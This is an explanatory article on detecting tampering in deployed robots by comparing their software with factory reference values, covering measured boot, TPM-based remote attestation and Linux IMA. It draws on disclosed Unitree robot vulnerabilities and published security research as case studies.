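# Checking deployed robots for tampering by comparing their software with factory specifications

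## What does it mean to compare a robot with its factory specification?

Comparing a robot with its factory specification means checking the software on the robot against a record of what the manufacturer shipped. Auditors do this to find tampering, because someone who gains access to a robot's computers can change the software they run. A tampered robot may still start up, drive its route and log in to its operator's network as usual. Security engineers developed the technique for PCs, servers and small connected devices, and there is still little evidence from robots.

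Checking a robot's login credentials cannot replace comparing its software with the factory specification. In *Standards-based Remote Attestation for Internet-of-Things Swarms*, Song, Vučinić and Watteyne describe a robot whose firmware (the software stored in a device's own chips that runs its hardware) has been altered by an attacker. The robot still holds its valid digital certificate and secret key, so it can join its swarm as before. The certificate identifies the robot but does not show what software it now runs.

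### What a robot's programming consists of

Complex robots run many programs. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took apart a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and mapped the software on its main computer. When the G1 is turned on, a bootloader (a small program that starts a larger one) loads the operating system, Ubuntu 20.04, a version of Linux. Its kernel is adapted to run time-critical code on schedule. A master service then starts the other programs in a fixed order. Networking and the updater start early, and the programs that control motion, estimate the body's position, and handle voice and chat start later.

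Many of these programs exchange messages through ROS 2, the Robot Operating System, a collection of software for building robots that runs on top of an ordinary operating system (Linux, Windows or macOS). At its core is middleware, which carries messages between components such as a camera driver, a route planner and a motor controller. Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robot Operating System 2* that sensors and actuators can contain their own microcontrollers, which are too small for a full copy of ROS 2. An auditor who inspects only the main computer's disk may therefore miss the program inside a knee joint, because it may be on a separate chip.

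A robot's programming also includes its settings and data. These include safety limits on speed and force, calibration values that correct for small differences between individual joints or cameras, and often neural-network weights, the numbers a network acquired in training. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, cite work on industrial robot controllers in which altered firmware and altered parameters could each undermine basic safety properties. A baseline that covered only programs would miss changes to the parameters. Surve and colleagues divide a humanoid into seven layers, from the physical body up to its interface with people. This division suits an analysis of attacks, but an auditor needs a simpler inventory of what each chip stores.

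| Component | What it does | Same on every unit of one model and release? |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | Starts the operating system | Normally yes, for one hardware revision |
| Motor-controller firmware | Turns movement commands into motor currents | Normally yes, for one hardware revision |
| Operating system | Runs programs and manages memory and devices | Program files yes; logs and network settings no |
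| Middleware (ROS 2) | Carries messages between programs | Program files yes; settings may differ |
| Applications | Walking, navigation, speech, updates | Yes, unless the customer adds some |
| Safety limits | Cap speed, force or working area | Factory defaults yes; values for one site no |
| Calibration | Corrects for differences between parts | No, by design |
| Identity data | Serial numbers, network addresses, secret keys | No, by design |
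| Neural-network weights | Recognise objects or choose movements | Yes, unless the robot goes on learning |

A single file can have both common and individual parts. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the G1 scrambles its configuration files with a transformation tied to the individual device. Two G1 robots with identical settings should therefore store different bytes, and an auditor who compared the raw files would see a difference even though the settings matched. The auditor would have to unscramble the files first or keep a separate record for each robot.

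### The comparison as a rule

Auditors compare hashes because copying every file off a robot and checking it byte by byte against the manufacturer's copy would be slow. A hash function computes a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one byte gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file. A hash of software on the robot is called a measurement, and the hash that an unmodified component should have is called its reference value.

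Small robots are powerful enough to hash their own firmware. Song and colleagues timed SHA-256 on the two chips used in DotBot, a robot a few centimetres across for teaching and research. Hashing a 520 kB string of bytes, the size of the largest firmware image they allow for, took about 780 milliseconds on the older chip and 728 on the newer, and the time grew in proportion to the amount of data. The benchmark included no tampered robots, so it doesn't measure how well the check detects tampering.

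With $c_i$ for the $i$-th component found on the robot, $H$ for the hash function and $R_i$ for the set of reference values allowed for that component on that robot, the rule is:

$$\text{pass if and only if } H(c_i) \in R_i \text{ for every component } i.$$

$R_i$ is a set because a manufacturer usually supports several releases at once, and being one update behind is not tampering. But the rule covers only the components on the list, so it misses any program that somebody has added unless the auditor also rejects anything unlisted. It would also accept an odd mixture of versions, such as last year's motor firmware under this year's motion controller, if each is allowed separately.

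Membership in a set is one of several tests in use. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) reference document on such checks, also lists equality with a single reference value, a position within a range, and consistency with other values in the same report. The consistency test can detect an odd mixture of values. The range test suits safety limits, but the auditor needs the setting itself rather than its hash, because raising a speed limit from 1.0 to 1.1 metres per second changes the hash as completely as raising it to 10.

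A valid digital signature shows who approved a piece of software, while a hash that matches a reference value shows which software it is. The manufacturer computes the signature from a file using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key approved that exact file. A three-year-old release with a known security hole still has a valid signature, and it fails the hash comparison only if the auditor has removed its hash from the list of reference values.

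### Secure boot, measured boot and remote attestation

Engineers apply hashes and signatures at different moments, under names that are easy to mix up.

Secure boot checks software while the machine starts and blocks any that fails. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes the version used in PCs and servers, where UEFI is the standard for start-up firmware. Before a piece of start-up software runs, the firmware checks it against a deny list and then an allow list, both of which contain hashes and certificates for checking signatures. The software runs only if it matches the allow list and not the deny list. In practice, some fast start-up modes skip these checks for programs that have not changed or that the machine uses often, and a machine may start normally after blocking a program it did not need.

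All of this happens inside the machine. NSA calls secure boot an "active, local device enforcement mechanism", and it cannot by itself prove the machine's state to an outsider, so a warehouse operator with fifty robots learns nothing directly from it.

*Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* distinguishes secure boot, which verifies the next piece of software before running it, from measured boot, which only records the software's hash in a trusted place for somebody to check later. That place is typically a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs reports of them with a key that software cannot read. Each layer measures the one above it before handing over control, so a bootloader that an attacker has replaced still runs, but only after the layer below has recorded its hash.

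How much of a robot's software the boot record covers depends on the bootloader and the operating system. By default, U-Boot, a bootloader for embedded devices, measures the Linux kernel, the initial file system that the kernel loads and the start-up options, according to U-Boot's *Measured Boot*. GRUB, a bootloader more familiar from PCs, logs every command it executes and every file it loads, according to GNU's manual. ROS 2 and the program that makes a robot walk would normally load after the bootloader has finished, so even a flawless boot record contains no information about them unless the operating system continues measuring.

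Remote attestation lets another party, the verifier, check a device's measurements. *DB-PAISA* (Bagayatkar, Kim and Tsudik, 2024), a paper on small connected devices, describes the usual exchange. The verifier sends the device a challenge, a value it has not used before. The device returns a report that only it could have produced, covering both its software and the challenge, and the verifier uses the report to decide what state the device is in. The challenge prevents an attacker from recording an honest report and replaying it later.

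A machine can have any one of these without the others. The NSA warns that some administrators see TPM attestation working and assume that secure boot is also on, when it may be off.

### Who checks whom

RFC 9334 is informational and not on the standards track, according to its own status note, although people often call it an Internet standard. It prescribes no message format and is useful mainly for its vocabulary. To see how the terms work, suppose that a warehouse robot moves shelves, and that the server that assigns jobs will give it none until it has passed a check.

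The robot is the attester, and its report about itself is evidence. The verifier, which might be a server that the warehouse's security team runs, compares the evidence with the baseline and issues a result. The job server is the relying party because it acts on the result. In the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues, the relying party initially assumes that the attester does not comply, so a robot that sends nothing gets no work.

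The manufacturer normally supplies the reference values. It is normally also the endorser, which vouches that the robot's signing key is stored in genuine hardware and that the hardware takes measurements properly. If the manufacturer also runs the verifier, the warehouse is relying on a single company to say what the software should be, whether the hardware can be trusted, and whether the robot passes the check.

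Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In RFC 9334's passport model, the robot sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to the job server. In the background-check model, the robot gives its evidence to the job server, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer. Song and colleagues use the background-check model for their swarm, with the verifier on the central server. The passport model would let a robot with poor reception reuse an earlier result, but the job server would then be relying on older information. If the verifier is unreachable, the robot may get no result and stand idle even though nobody has found anything wrong with it.

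Our warehouse robot also has motor controllers and a laser scanner with their own processors. RFC 9334 calls this kind of system a composite device, in which one lead attester collects evidence from the other parts and passes it on. Its example is a large network router with many slots, but a robot with a main computer and a dozen joints is organized the same way. This arrangement assumes that each part can produce evidence.

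The measurements may also be older than the report that contains them. A robot may measure its software when it starts on Monday and sign the report on Friday, and the challenge proves only that the signature is fresh. Birkholz and colleagues expect the signer to ensure that the older values are still valid, and they concede that a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence.

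### Four possible outcomes

Either somebody has tampered with the robot or nobody has, and the check either passes or fails.

| | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tampered with the robot | Correct pass | False alarm |
| Somebody has tampered with the robot | Missed tampering | Correct detection |

An auditor sees whether a robot passes the check and has to infer whether its software has been tampered with. How reliable that inference is depends on how rare tampering is. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots, two have altered software, and the check catches both but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998. About twelve robots fail the check, and only two of them, or one in six, have altered software.

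A mismatch proves that the bytes differ from every version on the list, but the hash contains no information about who changed them, how much or why. *What measured boot and trusted boot means for Linux* notes that the process has to allow for authorised upgrades and security patches, which change the measurements just as an intruder's tampering would. A technician's legitimate repair can also change them. A failed check therefore calls for an investigation, starting with which component failed and whether its hash belongs to a release missing from the baseline.

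A robot can match its factory specification and still have security problems that shipped with it. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for the robot-security company Alias Robotics, found that the G1 kept open connections to outside servers and sent them data on its state and from its sensors without the user's explicit consent. No intruder had added this behavior. A G1 running exactly the software he examined would match a baseline drawn from that release and would still transmit the data. The same release included a version of ROS 2 whose support had ended in May 2023, more than two years before his report. A match would confirm that this unsupported version was installed.

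Even an indicator that a protection is working can be wrong. BlackLotus, malicious software for Windows PCs, exploited a flaw in a Windows bootloader. According to the NSA, affected machines still showed secure boot as active and enforcing after it had stopped protecting the later stages of start-up. Birkholz and colleagues write that a system that passes the check is in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and whoever writes the baseline sets that value.

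### Files and behaviour

"Factory specification" can mean two documents. One lists files and settings with their reference values. The other describes how the robot should behave, such as stopping within half a metre when a person steps into the aisle or never lifting more than its rated load. Comparing hashes checks a robot only against the list of files. A robot can pass that check and still run into somebody because its laser scanner is dirty or the shipped program has a fault. A driving test can miss tampering, since altered software that waits for a particular date would pass every trial held before then.

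Most existing methods check files. Bagayatkar and colleagues state that their system detects modified software and that runtime attacks, which subvert a program while it executes and can leave the stored code unchanged, are outside its scope. They consider runtime attestation, which checks execution, too demanding for most small devices. RFC 9334 would permit broader checks, since its definition of evidence includes telemetry as well as measurements. It is harder to specify the correct behavior to compare that evidence with. A manufacturer can compute the correct hash of a file in under a second, but nobody has a complete list of the correct movements for a robot in a busy warehouse.

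## Which known compromises of robots would a comparison have caught?

A check of stored software would have caught intruders who left a changed or added file on the robot, provided the baseline covered that file. It would have missed intruders who worked only in the robot's memory, and it would have passed robots that left the factory with the unwanted behaviour built in. Most of the recent cases involve one manufacturer, Unitree. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches says this is because Unitree's robots are available and affordable, so researchers can get them. The shortage of cases from other makers is therefore weak evidence that their robots are safer.

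### UniPwn

On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack on the Bluetooth interface that owners use to connect Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. It let anyone within Bluetooth range gain root access (full control of the operating system) on the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. The same flaw affected all four models because they share firmware. According to NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, all Unitree models descend from one codebase, with one main branch for the G1 and another for the Go2.

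Unitree itself had shipped the flaw, so a new G1 would have matched every reference value while remaining open to anyone nearby who knew the method. A software comparison could have detected changes an intruder made after exploiting the flaw, but not the flaw itself.

Those changes depend on the intruder. The demonstration that Makris and Finisterre published only rebooted the robot, so a later comparison would probably have found every program intact. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could do worse by planting a program in the robot's start-up routine that sends data out and disables the installation of new firmware without the user knowing. The two researchers also warned that an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and infect them. An auditor who had no factory record and compared the robots in one room only with each other might then find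 them identical even though all were infected.

Makris's implant would have to remain in the robot's storage to survive a restart, which makes it a good target for a comparison. If it altered an existing start-up script, the script's hash would change. If it was a separate program, the auditor would find it only by flagging files missing from the factory's list. Either way, the measurement has to come from something the implant doesn't control, because software with root access could intercept the request and return the factory's hashes.

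Besides start-up scripts, Mayoral-Vilches also names the G1's master service and its scrambled configuration files as hiding places. In *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter paper on the same robot, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) report that they fully broke the outer layer of scrambling but only partly worked out the inner one. Without the manufacturer's help, an auditor could detect a later change to a configuration file by recording its hash at delivery, but might be unable to tell whether the change was a new volume level or a hidden program.

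A comparison could also catch the blocked updates, but only if the baseline required the new release. Suppose an operator orders an update for twenty robots and one keeps the old files. An intruder could make that robot display the new version number, but its files would still have the old hashes. If the baseline still accepted the old release, the robot's unaltered files would pass.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped answering them in July. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would roll out updates soon. (NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) concerns a separate weakness in the protection of the update files.) The patch closes the Bluetooth opening but does not necessarily remove what somebody installed beforehand, and Makris's implant would block the patch. Operators whose robots had been near strangers before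 the update would have good reason to compare the robots' software with the factory specifications. Makris worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2. He and Finisterre tried to warn the force before going public but got no reply.

### The G1 EDU flaws of August 2026

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to gain root access, this time to the "Locomotion PC" of the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model from the G1. The public catalogue of software flaws lists them as CVE-2026-76639 and CVE-2026-76640. According to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a Russian-language report on the disclosure, this computer controls the camera, speaker and motors, so anyone who takes it over in effect controls the robot. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots and reported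 that they affect firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2.

The two routes leave different traces. According to Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-76639*, 2026), an attacker who uses CVE-2026-76639 adds a file to a folder from which one of the robot's services runs scripts. Every file that Unitree shipped can stay unchanged, so only an auditor who rejects files that aren't on the factory list would find the attacker's script.

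However, rejecting every unlisted file would cause trouble on this robot, because the flaw is in a function that owners may legitimately use to upload documents to the robot's chat assistant. A workable baseline would have to allow unknown files in the assistant's document folder and forbid them in any folder whose contents the robot executes. A monthly audit could also easily come too late, because an intruder with root access can delete the script once it has run.

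INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes an attack that starts over Bluetooth and overwrites part of a running service's memory, so that the service executes the attacker's instructions with root access. The service's program file on the disk does not change, so its hash stays the same throughout the attack. Restarting the robot loads a clean copy from the disk, which removes both the intrusion and the evidence of it. Runtime attestation, which checks software as it runs, is meant to detect such attacks. In his 2025 audit of the G1, Mayoral-Vilches listed the lack of runtime attestation among the robot's main weaknesses.

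Even this attack may leave a trace in storage. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains that Laflamme's full demonstration also wrote text into a Wi-Fi settings file, so that the robot joined a network he controlled. An auditor could find the unfamiliar network in that file if the file had not changed back. Comparing the file with a factory hash would not reveal the tampering, because every customer has a different network, so the baseline would need to list the networks permitted at that site.

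An auditor often cares less about how an intruder got in than about what the intruder did next. Laflamme, quoted by Paganini, said an intruder could replace the neural networks that the robot uses to recognise things, tamper with its perception and movement software, or disable collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds (41 kg). For any of these changes to survive a restart, the intruder would have to write something to the robot's storage. A replaced network would have a different hash from the one Unitree shipped. Disabling collision detection might change only one value in a settings file, and the auditor would have to know the intended factory value. Laflamme also mentioned spying on people through the robot's camera and microphones, which an intruder might do using programs already on board, leaving no altered file to find.

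### Fixes that a comparison cannot see

Part of the Bluetooth attack depended on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which would supply a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. Unitree corrected this in July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. The correction made every G1 EDU harder to attack but changed nothing on the robots themselves, so their measurements would have been the same before and after it.

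It is less clear whether the flaws in the robot's own firmware have been fixed. The Hacker News reported on 28 August that it could not confirm a fixed release from the Unitree guidance it could access. A few days later, Хакер reported Laflamme's statement that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems, but the company had not announced whether any public firmware contained them. Normally the auditor would delete the reference values of vulnerable releases, so that robots still running them fail the check. Version 1.5.2 is vulnerable, but without a confirmed replacement the auditor has to choose between passing robots with known flaws and failing the entire fleet.

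Laflamme showed that one compromised G1 could attack another, but limited the test to two robots in one room. The fix to the cloud service blocks the exact sequence of steps he used. Nobody has shown how far such an infection would spread through a warehouse.

### Tampering with settings

Intruders can also change how a robot moves without touching its programs. The best-known early work on this is *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, which Davide Quarta and five colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. Mayoral-Vilches says their hands-on investigation found firmware backdoors and ways around authentication that abstract modelling would not have predicted. According to Surve and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated tampering with both parameters and firmware on such controllers.

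Parameters are hard to audit, as a hypothetical example shows. An industrial arm reaches one metre from its shoulder joint, and somebody changes that joint's stored calibration by one degree. The tool at the end of the arm is now off by about 17 millimetres, enough to put a weld in the wrong place. A comparison would miss the change because the controller's firmware and the welding program still match their reference values, and the calibration file never had a factory hash.

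A range test may also miss the change. If healthy arms of this model have calibration offsets between minus two and plus two degrees, a change from 0.3 to 1.3 degrees stays inside the range. To catch it, the auditor needs the value recorded for this arm at delivery or at its last authorised service.

A more recent flaw, in the Go2, let an attacker tie code to a button on the robot's hand-held controller, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026). The code runs with root access when somebody presses the button, and the assignment survives a reboot. Before the button is pressed, the robot could behave normally, so a test drive that never used the button would reveal nothing. An inspection of stored data could reveal the assignment, but only if the auditor had included button assignments in the baseline.

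### Behaviour that the factory shipped

Unitree shipped the Go1, an older robot dog, with an undocumented remote-access service. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a disclosure by the group Austin Hackers Anonymous, explains that the service started whenever the robot did and opened a tunnel through the owner's firewall. Anyone with a valid key for the service could control the robot and reach other machines on the same network. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), people without a login could also see where Go1 robots were and watch live video from any that were online. Makris and Finisterre, who later published UniPwn, found the service while tinkering with their own Go1s. Makris told Axios he could not say whether Unitree had intended a surveillance backdoor or had just been sloppy.

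A comparison would have passed every one of these robots, because the manufacturer shipped them with the service installed. Unitree cancelled the known key two days after the public disclosure in March 2025, but the service stayed on the robots, and AHA! advised owners to disable it in case the company ever issued another key. Owners who followed this advice would have changed their robots' start-up configuration, so a strict comparison would have raised false alarms about those robots while passing the ones still running the backdoor.

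A comparison would also miss a backdoor in a neural-network task planner if it was already there when the manufacturer computed the reference values, because the planner would match them. Surve and colleagues cite supply-chain attacks that researchers have demonstrated on vision-language models for robotic manipulation.

The dispute over the G1's telemetry, the data it reports to its maker, is less clear-cut. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded a G1's outgoing traffic for ten minutes on 9 September 2025. Every 300 seconds, the robot sent a message of about 4.5 kilobytes containing the battery's state, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and a list of running services. The robot connected to the servers within five seconds of starting and reconnected automatically after an interruption.

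Whether the robot also sent sound and pictures is uncertain. The summary of Mayoral-Vilches's longer report includes audio and visual data in what the G1 transmits. The joint paper reports that the robot's microphones and cameras were feeding data to its internal network, but that a limited inspection could not confirm that this data left the robot. It also gives a measured rate of about 1.03 megabits per second to the main server. The status messages, at 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes, average roughly 0.12 kilobits per second, so they account for almost none of that traffic. The paper does not establish what the rest was.

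Unitree disputes the accusation of secret collection. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), the company replied that its robots work offline by default, that users must authorise an internet connection, and that connected robots send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status. The recorded messages contain more than a serial number, but they do not refute Unitree's description of the data, because battery and joint readings could reasonably count as health status.

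Hashing the G1's files cannot settle this argument because both sides describe software that Unitree shipped. An auditor would learn more by recording the robot's network traffic and comparing it with a written list of permitted destinations and data.

### Demonstrations and attacks in the field

Nearly all the break-ins described above are demonstrations by researchers. Surve and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had publicly documented a major cyberattack on a humanoid. The only claim of tampering in the field comes from Unitree and concerns the Go1. In a statement quoted by Axios, the company said that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for the remote-access service and used it to "modify data and programs within the user's machine". Unitree may well know this from its own investigation, but the claim also shifts some of the blame onto the hackers, and neither Axios nor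 Pandaily reports independent confirmation.

If the claim is true, a comparison could have found the altered programs on any robot that still carried them, although it would not have flagged the backdoor the hackers used. Neither outlet reports which programs changed, how many robots were involved, or how Unitree found out, so there is no evidence that anyone detected this tampering by comparing software. The researchers found the other problems by taking robots apart, analysing their programs and watching their network traffic. None of them reports testing whether a comparison with factory hashes would have detected the attacks, so the answers in the fourth column are inferences from what each attack changed.

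| Type of change | Case | Does it survive a restart? | Would a check of stored software reveal it? | Laboratory or field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or added files | UniPwn, with an implant in the start-up routine | Yes | Yes, if the check covers start-up files, rejects unlisted ones and gets honest measurements | Makris's warning, not a reported attack |
| Altered or added files | G1 EDU, CVE-2026-76639: a planted script | Yes, unless the intruder deletes it | Yes, if the check rejects unlisted files in that folder | Laboratory |
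| Altered or added files | Go1: programs changed through the remote-access service | Not reported | Yes, for listed programs that still differ | Field, according to Unitree alone |
| Altered settings | Industrial robot controllers, 2017: changed parameters | Yes, if the controller stores them | Only with the correct values for that robot | Laboratory |
| Altered settings | Go2, CVE-2026-27509: code tied to a controller button | Yes | Only if the baseline covers button assignments | Laboratory |
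| Altered settings | G1 EDU, CVE-2026-76640: changed Wi-Fi settings | Probably, until somebody resets them | Only with a list of permitted networks | Laboratory |
| Memory-only intrusion | G1 EDU, CVE-2026-76640: overwritten memory of the Bluetooth service | No | No | Laboratory |
| Memory-only intrusion | UniPwn, as published: a forced reboot | No lasting change to programs reported | Probably not | Laboratory |
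| Factory-shipped behaviour | Go1: undocumented remote-access service | Yes | No, because it matches the baseline | On customers' robots |
| Factory-shipped behaviour | G1: telemetry to outside servers | Yes | No, because it matches the baseline | In the shipped product; researchers recorded it on a G1 they were testing |

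## How does a robot prove what software it is running?

A robot can prove what software it is running if each stage of its start-up records the hash of the next stage in a security chip, and the chip signs the record for a verifier. The operating system cannot give this proof alone, because software with root access, such as the implant Makris described, could answer every request with the factory's hashes. The first hash must come from code that an intruder cannot change, and the signing key must be stored where an intruder's software cannot read it. Experiments on robots have tested only parts of this procedure.

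### Recording and reporting the start-up

A TPM contains several registers, each of which holds one hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record the start-up. It can only extend them, which means that the TPM joins the old value to a new measurement, hashes the pair and stores the result. With $\|$ for joining two strings of bytes, the rule is:

$$\text{new value} = H(\text{old value} \,\|\, \text{measurement})$$

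Francillon, Nguyen and colleagues write in *A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* that these registers return to their initial value only when the machine restarts. An intruder could therefore erase a measurement by restarting the robot, but the start-up code would then measure the altered software again.

Suppose that a robot's first program sits in read-only memory (ROM), where nobody can rewrite it. This program hashes the bootloader, extends a register with the hash, and only then runs the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the kernel. Each stage also adds an entry to an event log, an ordinary list of what it measured and in what order. When a verifier later wants to check the robot, five things happen:

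1. The verifier sends a fresh random number.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with that number. Engineers call the signed report a quote.
3. The robot returns the quote and the event log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then replays the log. It starts from the register's initial value, applies the extend rule to each entry, and compares the result with the value that the TPM signed.
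5. The verifier compares each entry in the log with its reference value.

Replaying the log shows only whether it matches what the TPM received, so a log that lists an intruder's program can still replay perfectly. The verifier decides in the last step whether the software is acceptable.

The log lets the verifier check each stage separately. Without it, the verifier would have to compare the final register value with a list of permitted ones. Three stages with four supported releases each would give 64 possible values, and a mismatch would not show which stage differed. The log needs no protection of its own because, if it were changed, replaying it would no longer produce the value in the register.

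*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes a workflow of this kind for network equipment. Like RFC 9334, it is an informational IETF document, not a standard.

### A three-stage boot with an altered kernel

A toy hash function writes two numbers side by side and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. Extending a register that holds 12 with the measurement 34 therefore gives the remainder of 1234, which is 70. In the factory's software, the bootloader has the measurement 12, the kernel 34 and the motion program 56. An intruder has changed the kernel, so its measurement is now 35.

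| Stage | Which code measures it | Factory software: measurement, then register | Altered kernel: measurement, then register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before start-up | | register 0 | register 0 |
| Bootloader | Program in ROM | 12, register 12 | 12, register 12 |
| Kernel | Bootloader | 34, register 70 | 35, register 71 |
| Motion program | Kernel | 56, register 72 | 56, register 75 |

If the altered robot sends its true log (12, 35, 56), the replay gives 75, which matches the quote. But the verifier finds that 35 does not belong to any permitted kernel, so the robot fails the check and the auditor knows to examine the kernel. If the intruder instead replaces the log with a clean one (12, 34, 56), the replay gives 72, which does not match the 75 that the TPM signed, so the robot still fails.

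The intruder could also defeat the toy function by extending the register once more with the number 41, because 7541 leaves the remainder 72. The quote would then match the clean log, and the robot would pass. The scheme depends on the fact that, with SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that brings the register to a chosen value.

The last entry in the altered robot's log is correct, but an auditor can't rely on it, because the altered kernel took that measurement and could have recorded 56 while starting a different motion program. The kernel could not hide its own measurement, because the bootloader had extended the register before the kernel ran. An auditor who finds a mismatch at one stage should therefore treat every later entry as unverified.

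The first stage of start-up must also be trustworthy. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the documentation of an open-source attestation system, warns that a TPM does not ensure that log entries describe what really happened. In its example of a server, a separate management controller loads the start-up firmware, which gives the chain a trustworthy beginning. A robot needs something equivalent, such as a first program stored in ROM, because if anyone could rewrite that program, it could report false measurements and the TPM would still sign them.

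Keylime also recommends checking the bootloader's hash when secure boot is already on, because vendors cannot easily revoke the key that signed an old, flawed bootloader without preventing many machines from starting.

### Matching the chip to the robot

The signature on a quote shows that a genuine TPM produced it, but not which robot contains that TPM. Each TPM has a unique endorsement key and usually a certificate from its maker. According to Keylime, this certificate by design contains no information about the device the TPM is later installed in.

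Suppose robots 7 and 8 are the same model and an intruder has altered robot 7. If the verifier has no record of which chip is in which robot, robot 7 could forward its challenge to robot 8 and return robot 8's clean report as its own. The verifier would accept the report because the random number would be fresh and the signature genuine. To prevent this, the operator can record each chip's public key when the robot arrives, or the manufacturer can issue a certificate that ties the key to the robot's serial number. A mix-up in these records could make the verifier compare a robot with another model's baseline, causing a false alarm or a false pass.

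### Files opened after start-up

Linux can continue the record beyond the kernel to ROS 2, the motion programs and the neural networks. It does this with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that hashes files as programs use them. *PDRIMA* (Mao and Chang, 2025) divides IMA's work into four functions. IMA collects a hash when a program runs or reads a file, and stores it in a list while extending a TPM register. It can also appraise a file by comparing its hash with a trusted value stored on the machine, and it supports attestation, in which a remote verifier receives the list with a signature from the TPM. A policy determines which files IMA measures, for example by location, owner or type of use.

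The list of files normally has its own register, number 10. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, part of the IMA documentation, says the first entry is a hash of registers 0 to 9, which record the start-up. This entry ties the list to the software that started the robot, so the verifier can detect a list that began after different start-up software ran. It does not identify a particular session, because the same start-up software always gives the same hash.

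A working robot keeps opening files, so its list may grow after the TPM signs the quote but before the robot sends the list. As the IMA documentation prescribes, the verifier replays entries only until the calculated value matches the quote, and it leaves any remaining entries for the next check.

An experiment with ROS 2 shows why measurement has to continue after the kernel has loaded. In *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019), DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar altered OpenSSL, an encryption library that ROS 2's security functions relied on, and tampered with a configuration file. They could then read protected data or manipulate the robot platform directly. A boot record that stopped at the kernel would have looked normal. The researchers point out that checking a file's hash only at download gives no protection against later changes.

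IMA could have recorded the altered library when a ROS 2 program loaded it. The configuration file would appear in the list only if the policy covered it, and the verifier would need the correct hash for that robot. Text files are a more general weakness, and robots keep many of their settings and start-up instructions in them. Mao and Chang mention USIM, a separate tool that other researchers built to measure text files IMA does not cover.

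IMA would also help with the planted script in the G1 EDU case, which an intruder could delete before the next audit. If IMA's policy covered scripts, the kernel would have extended the register before the script ran, and deleting the file would not undo this. The intruder could remove the entry from the list, but the replay would then fail. But restarting the robot would clear both the register and the list, so the verifier would have to collect reports often enough to get one after the script ran and before the next restart.

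According to Keylime, the list records a file's hash at the time of access and cannot guarantee the file's current state. The TPM also does not check where a measurement comes from, so any program on the machine can extend the register with false entries, though it cannot delete true ones. The list takes up kernel memory in proportion to its length, which can become a problem, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Measurements Export and Delete*. A robot that runs for months between restarts is likely to have this problem.

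IMA also relies on the kernel it is part of. The boot record can show that the right kernel started, but an intruder who later takes over that kernel in memory could stop IMA from recording anything more. Mao and Chang describe several attempts to move the measuring code out of the kernel and into TrustZone, a protected area that many ARM processors provide. Researchers have found flaws in the software inside TrustZone too, so Mao and Chang built a system that also measures that software. They ran their prototype on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small general-purpose computer, not a robot.

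### Attestation on small controllers

A TPM suits a robot's main computer better than the controller in each joint. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues say in *SMART* that a TPM costs about as much as a low-end microcontroller, so adding one would roughly double the chip cost of a simple motor controller. Their design instead uses a secret key and a short program in ROM, with small changes to the microcontroller's circuits so that only this program can read the key.

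The verifier sends a random number $n$ and the addresses $a$ and $b$ that mark the start and end of a region of memory. The program in ROM then computes a checksum with the secret key $K$. Leaving out some further parameters, the checksum is:

$$C = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(a \,\|\, b \,\|\, n \,\|\, \text{contents of memory from } a \text{ to } b)$$

The robot computes a checksum of its memory and a random number using HMAC, a standard way of hashing data together with a key, here $K$. The verifier also has $K$ and knows what the memory should contain, so it computes the same checksum and compares the two. A plain hash would not work, because malicious software could hash a clean copy of the firmware and send the result. Because the checksum includes the random number, the verifier needs the firmware itself, not just a stored hash of it. A manufacturer that publishes hashes but keeps its motor firmware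 secret would therefore have to run this check itself.

Francillon and colleagues worked out which properties the attestation program must have. They derived each one from an attack that would succeed without it.

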